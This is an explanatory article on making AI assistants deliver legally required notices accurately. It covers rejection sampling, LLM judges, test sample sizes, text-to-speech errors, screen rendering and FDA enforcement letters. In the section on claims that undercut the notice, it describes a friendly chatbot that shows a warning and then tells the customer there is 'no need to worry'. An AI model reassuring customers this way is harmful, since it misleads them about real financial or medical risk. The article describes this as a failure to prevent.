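Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, it is impossible in general to train a model that follows g directly and never needs a second draft, though such a model would be more efficient. P ≠ NP is a widely believed conjecture. It implies that for some puzzles, checking a solution is easy but no fast method can always find one.

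The proof uses a model that writes down such a puzzle and a proposed solution, and a check that accepts only correct solutions. A model that followed g exactly would write only solvable puzzles. One could therefore use its probabilities to tell quickly whether any puzzle is solvable, which contradicts the conjecture.

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that always reproduces one fixed sentence, which is a far easier task. For mandated text, it matters more that ordinary fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, as the same paper points out. Fine-tuning can therefore make a wrong word rare but can't exclude it. Slides by Kim and colleagues make the same point about a common kind of reinforcement learning.

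Their own method, GUARD, first trains a model to come close to g and then applies rejection sampling to its drafts. They show that the remaining error has two parts:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(AR)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, a′ is the trained model, g′ is the distribution of its accepted drafts, and AR is its acceptance rate. Neither part can be negative, so training a′ to be closer to g limits both the distortion in the accepted drafts and the number of rejected drafts.

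In one test, a small model had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, cutting the average number of drafts from about 435 to fewer than three. In another test, a model had to give a sad story a very happy ending, and GUARD raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.306. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became more alike and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

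Drafts pass much more often when a futures adviser puts the 130-token US statement in the prompt. If the model gets 99.99% of tokens right, about 98.7% of drafts pass, so the system needs 1.013 drafts on average. If errors in different drafts are independent, the chance that three drafts all fail is about two in a million (0.013³), compared with 169 in a million for two drafts.

### When every draft fails for the same reason

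Suppose the adviser updates the store but forgets to update one of its prompts, which still contains the CFTC's old statement. The software uses that prompt for 2% of a million replies. For each of those 20,000 replies, the model copies the old statement into all three drafts, and the check rejects them. The number of replies that fail three times therefore rises from two to about 20,002.

A prompt that limits replies to 80 words, or a copyright filter that cuts the statement short, can also affect every draft. Under greedy decoding, retrying with the same prompt will usually produce the same mistake.

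After the second or third failure, code should therefore insert the current master text into the reply as a fallback. If the store has no text in force, the system should fail closed and show a stored message that refers the client to a member of staff. The system should also alert the developers to three failures in a row, because these should be extremely rare if errors are independent. Two such cases in one morning probably have a common cause.

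The adviser has to build a way to insert the statement anyway, so inserting it from the start is simpler. The comparison can still catch a broken template or a component that changes the text later.

If the store contains the old statement, the check will pass every outdated copy and reject correct ones. A second language model might catch this. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models on the similar task of judging whether an answer cited a technical standard for the internet that a newer one had replaced. The models received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some tests also a line from a record of replacements.

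With a correct record, the models caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so that the record wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The models caught this many of the 24:

| Model | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
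| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models mostly missed replacements because they followed the record, even when the documents they were given suggested a replacement. With the warning, three models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, up from none before the warning. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to have code check the dates in the store and a person regularly compare the store with the official source.

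### Replies that appear word by word

Many chat services stream their replies, showing each word as the model produces it. A check on the whole reply can finish only after the last word, so the customer may read a faulty warning before the service can replace it.

The simplest solution is to buffer the reply until the check has finished. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the customer waits eight seconds for a 400-token reply, and longer if the first draft fails. To shorten the wait, the system can stream the ordinary text and hold back only the passage that should contain the notice. But this works only if the software can detect where the notice starts, and it doesn't catch a softened version of the notice elsewhere in the reply.

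If the system sends the notice first, users don't have to wait for the fixed text. Code displays the UK warning at the top of the screen, or the US statement in a card with the simulated result, and the model's explanation then streams below. However, the system must decide whether the notice is required before the model writes anything, and the answer to a neutral question may turn into a promotion. The firm could show the warning in every conversation about brewery shares, or hold back each sentence until a classifier has checked it for promotion.

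Streaming also complicates normalisation, because joining two normalised pieces of text can produce text that isn't normalised. One piece might end with the "e" of "José" and the next begin with a separate accent. The software should therefore join the pieces first and normalise the result.

### Rules that allow different wording

An exact comparison can't establish whether a lender's reworded credit notice is substantially similar to the official one, or whether a drug advertisement conveys every important risk. This problem is older than generative AI. In 2022 the FCA refused to let firms write their own warnings for high-risk investments, partly because it had seen too many that played down the risks or hid them in jargon. It added that compliance is hard to monitor when firms can choose their own wording.

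Code can still check some of the content, such as the list of protected grounds in a credit notice. Patterns that allow some variation can find more, but their accuracy depends on how the model writes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) used a strict and a looser set of patterns to look for investment disclosures, such as a warning that customers may lose their principal.

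The strict patterns confirmed 99% of the disclosures that the looser ones found in text from a model trained to include them. They confirmed 44% for a model trained only to write in a different, much shorter style. The looser patterns also missed some disclosures in the original model's answers, nearly all because of word order. Han could not verify afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. A deployer should still retest its patterns whenever the model or its style changes.

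Language models can judge meaning, but the available evidence gives little reason to rely on them alone. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,020 questions and answers about finance, which experts had labelled under Chinese regulations. On the answers, the best general-purpose model had an F1 score of 64 out of 100, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 85. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. About 31% of the answers broke a rule, so a model that flagged every answer would score about 47 if F1 was calculated in the usual way.

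The experts agreed on only 86.9% of the labels at first. They then revised 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they couldn't resolve. The test covered many kinds of financial violation, from money laundering to poor record-keeping, so it doesn't show how well models would judge a particular disclosure.

Models may more easily recognise that a text is an advertisement, which often determines whether a notice is due. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), using 1,143 Instagram posts with labels such as "#ad" removed. With the full Dutch advertising rules and explanatory notes in its prompt, gpt-5-nano was right about 95% of the posts it classified as advertisements but missed 14% of the real ones. With only the names of the rules, it missed 9%, so adding legal text to the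 prompt doesn't necessarily help a model catch more advertisements.

Missing text can be especially hard to detect. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a model that checked applications against a lender's policy. It detected missing collateral in one case but did not flag missing covenants (the borrower's promises to the lender) in another. A judge should therefore answer a separate question about each required point and quote the words that satisfy it. Code can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the reply.

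Models can also miss formatting. Eglovitch reports that Jason Cober, the former FDA project manager, asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate a warning letter in which some text was underlined for emphasis. Neither program detected the underlining. It may have disappeared when software converted the letter to plain text, in which case no model could have detected it. The UK warning must include bold and underlined text, so code should check the formatting instructions directly, and a separate check of the screen is needed to confirm what the customer sees.

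Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 credit notices omit a required point, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct notices. It then flags 900 faulty notices and 4,950 correct ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. This is workable if the lender replaces each flagged notice with an approved version, but not if a lawyer has to read all 5,850. Retries don't help with the other 100 faulty notices, because the system releases any draft that the judge passes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD's guarantee, too, is only as good as its check.

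### How many tests are enough

After n independent tests without an error, a deployer can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
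|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), which searched models' answers for the names of fake brands, reports no false alarms in 275 checks. But for a model with only 55 checks, the false-alarm rate could still be 6.5% or more. The paper used a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n, which would give 5.5% for 55 checks.

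If one of the 300,000 tests fails, the deployer can no longer claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level. It would need about 474,000 tests with no more than one failure. It can't ignore the failure or repeat the trial until one has no failures.

The tests also have to resemble real use, and the deployer has to start again whenever the vendor updates the model.

Running 300,000 tests is practical when a rule requires exact wording, because code can grade the replies. When a rule requires certain content but not exact wording, a person has to grade each reply, or at least measure how often an automated grader is wrong. At two minutes per reply, grading 300,000 replies would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Grading 3,000 would take 100 hours but could only show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

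When code inserts the required text, engineers can instead inspect that code and test each master text in every place it can appear. They still need a large trial to measure how often the trigger misses a reply that requires the notice.

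## Speech, layout and surrounding claims

A notice can match the master text character for character and still leave the deployer in breach. The customer may hear it at double speed, never open the panel that contains it, or be told in the next sentence not to worry about it. The FDA's standards for television and radio drug advertising cover several of these problems in detail.

### The FDA's five standards

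The standards govern how these advertisements present the major statement, the summary of a drug's main risks. The FDA wants people to "notice, attend to, and understand" those risks, and comparing text character by character can't show whether they do. The table pairs each standard in the FDA's guide for small companies with a similar fault in an AI assistant.

| Standard | Format | Similar fault in an assistant |
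|---|---|---|
| 1. Language that consumers readily understand | Both | A risk described in a doctor's term |
| 2. Speech at least as understandable as the rest of the advertisement in volume, articulation and pacing | Both | A voice agent that speeds up for the notice |
| 3. The statement in speech and on-screen text at the same time | Television | Captions that paraphrase the speech |
| 4. Text that is easy to read, given its size, font, contrast and position | Television | Pale grey type under the reply |
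| 5. No sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension | Both | An animation that plays beside the notice |

The last column is an analogy, because the standards cover advertisements in television or radio format and the FDA has not extended them to chatbots. However, the FDA has applied them to a YouTube video, so a company whose assistant appears as a talking figure on video has more reason to follow them than one whose assistant only uses text.

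Most of the standards call for judgement. The FDA sets no minimum type size. It also sets no reading level, because a necessary word such as "tuberculosis" can raise the score. It doesn't ban music or amusing drawings during the major statement, but considers whether they interfere in a particular advertisement. National Law Review describes a letter in which the agency objected to scenes of skateboarding, a dog and a DJ booth.

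The third standard is easier to check with software, because the on-screen text must use the same words as the speech, "not synonyms". In the FDA's example, a voice names dry mouth, headache and heartburn as a drug's most common side effects. The screen may show the whole sentence or only the three side effects. If it showed "acid reflux" instead of "heartburn", the advertisement would fail the standard, even though many viewers would treat the two as the same. The text must also appear when the matching speech begins and stay until about when it ends.

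Companies have failed this standard by putting either more or less on the screen than in the audio. In February 2026 the FDA objected to a television advertisement for Wegovy because its on-screen text included information missing from the corresponding audio, so a company can't make up for a short voiceover by putting extra risk information on the screen. In April the agency objected that a video for the cancer drug Nubeqa did not show the full transcript or the key phrases from the audio.

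An assistant that speaks and shows captions can meet a similar standard if code takes both the speech and the captions from one master text. Captions from a speech recogniser may contain transcription errors, and a model that writes its own captions may rephrase the notice.

### Reading the text aloud

Suppose a client calls the futures adviser and asks how the strategy would have done in 2020. Code inserts the correct 104-word statement, but the text-to-speech program that reads it to the client can still mispronounce, skip or repeat words.

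In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested two open text-to-speech programs, F5-TTS and Kokoro, on sentences that people had also recorded. They counted a word as an error only if at least one of three speech recognisers detected it in the human recording and none detected it in the synthetic one. In a single take, the programs missed between 0.4% and 1.1% of the words. At those rates, a reading of the 104-word statement would average about half an error to one error.

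The adviser's real error rate is probably lower. The main test set had many sentences with rare words, and nearly half of the errors that Borodin and colleagues examined were spelling variants such as "Bessy" and "Bessie" or problems in the text, not clear mispronunciations. Common words almost never went wrong. When F5-TTS had eight attempts at each sentence, it failed on none of 7,889 common words but on 10 of 298 very rare ones. The risk is greater for a drug company, whose notices contain names like "darolutamide".

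*Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) describes failures that affect much more than one word, in which programs fall silent, stop early or repeat themselves. Its remedy is to transcribe each attempt and keep the best. With two attempts, no such failures remained on a standard set of sentences, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that changing how a program chooses each sound token cut its word errors on English from 6.83% to 3.03%.

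Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, looked for repeated, skipped or invented words by measuring the length of each generated speech clip. Their rule flagged 2.5% or 4.1% of clips from Qwen3-TTS, depending on how it copied the speaker's voice, and 18.5% from an older program, XTTS-v2. They conclude that the rule overstates the problem, because only 54 of the 100 flagged clips they listened to contained such an error. But 3 of 100 unflagged clips also contained one, and unflagged clips are far more numerous, so the true rate for Qwen3-TTS may be no lower than the flagged rate. The rule is also a poor safeguard for a legal notice, because it flags clips that are too long, and skipping a sentence makes a clip shorter.

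A firm that clones its spokesperson's voice also risks speech errors if the transcript of the sample recording is wrong. Qwen3-TTS's default method uses both the recording and its transcript. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word of the transcript with a wrong one, the share of flagged clips rose from 1.1% to 14.4%, and most of the increase came from short samples. In 7% of clips, the wrong word was audible in the new speech, usually near the start. The firm should use a long sample and check its transcript, or choose the method that needs no transcript.

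### Checking speech with a transcript

Transcribing the audio and comparing the result with the master text can reject correct readings, because speech recognisers make mistakes. The recogniser that Borodin and colleagues used as their main judge missed 1.5% of common words even when a person read them. If those errors were independent, an exact comparison would reject about 79% of perfect readings of a 104-word statement. The recogniser missed 33% of very rare words in one set of human recordings and 67% in the other.

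Adding more recognisers reduces the false alarms, but all three missed 22% to 42% of the very rare words. A recogniser can also hide a real error by writing the word that the context suggests instead of the one the program spoke. For example, if the program drops the "un-" from "unlikely" and says "You are likely to be protected", the transcript might still read "unlikely".

It is better to prepare the audio once than to synthesise it from the fixed text on every call, because each new synthesis can introduce an error. An actor can record the statement, or a program can synthesise it, and a person at the firm listens to the whole file before approving it. The store keeps the file beside the written master text, with the same version and dates, and code plays it whenever the notice is due. Every caller then hears the same words, and the remaining possible errors are a wrong or outdated file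 and a bad telephone line.

Recording a notice costs more when it changes often or exists in many versions. A firm can avoid most of that cost by synthesising each audio file once and reusing it. Text that varies, such as the customer's name in the UK's personalised warning, still needs live synthesis, but the firm can limit the risk to those words by playing the rest from the file.

### Models that speak directly

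Some newer models produce speech themselves instead of passing finished text to a separate program. *OmniACBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such open models on reading short scripts aloud. When given only the script, the models had word error rates of 9% to 14%. Human readers had a rate of 5%, so some of the models' measured error came from the speech recogniser that transcribed the audio.

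Error rates were far higher when the models also received a spoken instruction and a picture that hinted at how to read the script, ranging from 104% for the best model to 596% for the worst. A rate can exceed 100% because every added word counts as an error, so the models must have said a great deal that was not in the script. A deployed voice agent also has to combine a script with other input, such as the caller's question, though not usually a picture.

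Many of these models write text before they speak, but checking that text is not enough. *SpokenUS* (2026) tested several in simulated customer conversations and found that their speech differed from their text by 10.5% to 15.7% of words, again including the recogniser's errors. A deployer using such a model should have code pause it and play the stored file. The file can use a similar voice so that the caller doesn't hear a sudden change of speaker.

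### Speed and interruptions

At 150 words a minute, the 104-word statement takes about 42 seconds. A voice agent that finishes it in 26 seconds is speaking at 240 words a minute. Under the FDA's second standard, a radio advertisement would be judged on whether the risks were harder to follow than the rest, so a firm that borrows the standard should compare the speed of the notice with that of the agent's ordinary speech. Code can make this comparison from the length of the audio.

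The firm shouldn't rely on asking a model to slow down. In the *OmniACBench* tests, human readers' speed differed by 66 words a minute between scripts meant to be read quickly and those meant to be read slowly, while the best model's speed differed by 6. Some models did much better when the instruction stated the speed explicitly.

Many voice agents also stop talking as soon as the caller speaks. A caller who says "right, OK" eight seconds into a required statement has heard about 20 words of it. The agent may treat the interruption as a new turn and move on, while the log contains the whole statement because code sent all of it for playback. There seem to be no published figures on how often callers cut off a required notice.

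The adviser can switch off interruption while the notice plays, or have the agent answer briefly and then restart the interrupted sentence. The log should record how much audio the client's line received. Playing the notice before the 18% gain also helps, because a client who hangs up halfway through the notice will not have heard the gain.

### What reaches the screen

The UK warning for unlisted shares has 162 characters. If a chat window shortens long messages to 100 characters until the customer taps "more", the visible text ends at "This is a high-risk investment", which looks like a complete sentence. The clause about protection is hidden, even though the stored message is word-for-word correct.

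Collapsed panels hide even more. In March 2026 the FDA objected to the homepage for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal symptoms (FDA, 2026). The page prominently displayed claims such as "Demonstrated safety profile in studies" and called the drug's active ingredient, lofexidine, the preferred choice for outpatients. The risk information was on the same page, but visitors had to click a header to see it. The FDA concluded that the "overall effect of this presentation" minimised the drug's risks. It also rejected the claim that Lucemyra was the only approved non-opioid medicine of its kind, since other lofexidine products had approval. The FDA later wrote that the company appeared to have corrected the violations.

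Some legally required text may be placed behind a click, as with the UK's linked risk summary, so the developer needs to know which texts qualify before using a standard "show more" component.

On a phone, the 104-word statement may fill the screen and push the trading result it qualifies out of sight. The on-screen keyboard can cover a warning fixed to the bottom of the page, and a dark colour scheme can make readable grey type almost invisible.

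The check should therefore run on the page as the browser displays it. A program that reads only the page's source will find the complete text even when a closed panel or cookie banner hides it from the reader. Test software can open the page in a real browser at several screen sizes, read the text that is visible without a click, and measure its size, contrast and position. It should repeat this after scrolling and with the on-screen keyboard open.

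A person should also look at the screenshots, because software can measure contrast but not whether a bright animation distracts from the text. A UK platform that tests each of ten master texts on six screen sizes, in light and dark modes, would have 120 screenshots. A reviewer could check them in an afternoon and would need to do so again only when a text or the design changed.

### Claims that undercut the notice

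The brewery chatbot could show the UK warning in full, in the right place, and then add, "That's just standard wording we have to include, so there's no need to worry." The warning would pass the character comparison and the rendering test, but a customer who believes the second sentence will ignore it. Models trained to be friendly can easily write such a line, especially to someone who sounds anxious.

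The FDA has objected to similar reassurance from human writers. A patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys claimed that "most side effects will resolve over time". According to Covington, the agency pointed out that the drug can have serious and sometimes fatal effects, and that 8% to 22% of patients in the clinical data stopped treatment because of adverse reactions. The brochure based its claim on a general article about targeted cancer therapy, not on evidence about Alymsys. It also directed patients to a page of safety information, but in the FDA's view this didn't make up for the risks missing from the brochure.

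The agency has taken the same view of disclaimers in other letters. A video for the drug Turalio said that outcomes may vary, but Covington reports that the FDA did not think this would "correct or mitigate" the suggestion that patients could return to their former selves. A video for the inhaler TOBI Podhaler suggested that people could use it "in the car". FDA Law Blog's *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (2026) explains that the approved instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions, and that the FDA found the video's more detailed instructions didn't correct the impression.

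Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* describes "net impression", the overall impression an advertisement leaves on consumers, as a long-standing test that the FDA now seems to enforce more strictly. The law firm AGG (2026) concludes that the agency reviews images and on-screen text as claims in their own right and does not accept small print as a remedy.

Some lawyers think the FDA has gone too far. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026) discusses an FDA letter about a video that described a diabetes medicine as having "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class. Sidley calls such statements factual, but the FDA said they misleadingly suggested the drug was superior. The firm finds the agency's motive unclear. The FDA's letters are a regulator's allegations, so they show what the agency will challenge, but a court might disagree.

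This kind of problem is hard for software to detect. A list of banned phrases would catch "no need to worry" but miss "plenty of our customers felt nervous at first". Fact-checking can miss it too. The website for Niktimvo, which treats a complication of transplants, stated that 75% of people (59 out of 79) had a response. The figures were right, but all 59 responses were partial, and Covington reports that the FDA considered the claim misleading even though the page defined both partial and complete responses. To catch that, a checker would need the trial results and an understanding of how patients interpret the word "response". A second model can judge the whole reply, but like all such judges it will miss some problems and raise some false alarms, and it can't assess images or layout if it receives only text.

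Limiting what the model can write around the notice is more reliable. The developer can forbid it to comment on the notice and have code end the reply as soon as the notice appears. If the customer then asks, "Should I be worried about that?", a stored answer approved by the compliance team is safer than a new one. Where the model must write freely near a notice, the firm should have people regularly read complete conversations, because the model may reassure the customer several messages later.

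### Translation

Before a firm shows a notice in another language, it should check whether the regulator has published an official version in that language. If so, that version becomes a separate master text. The UK's high-risk investment warnings have no official translation.

Without an official version, the firm has to approve a translation itself and take responsibility for it. A qualified translator can write it, and a second can translate it back into English without seeing the original. Someone with authority over compliance then compares the back-translation with the original English and signs off the result. This would catch a Spanish version that uses "puede que no esté protegido" ("you may not be protected") for "unlikely to be protected". A fluent translator or model could write that phrase without noticing that it softens the original. The brewery chatbot made the same error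 in English.

A model should not write its own translation of the notice during a conversation, because each translation would be new wording that nobody has approved. If the rule requires exact wording, it is also safest to show the English text above any translation, unless the rule allows the translation to replace it.

An accurate translation repeats any fault in the original. Bayer, the maker of Nubeqa, filed a Spanish television advertisement with a certificate of translation, and the FDA (2026) objected to it on the same grounds as the English video. Both mentioned heart disease as a serious side effect without saying that it can be fatal, and in both, the on-screen text did not match the speech. According to the FDA, Bayer appears to have since addressed the violations.

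The FDA's third standard requires the words on the screen in a television advertisement to match the words in the audio. If an assistant speaks English and shows Spanish captions, for example, the two do not match. A firm that follows the standard by analogy should offer the whole notice in Spanish, with its own approved recording and matching text.
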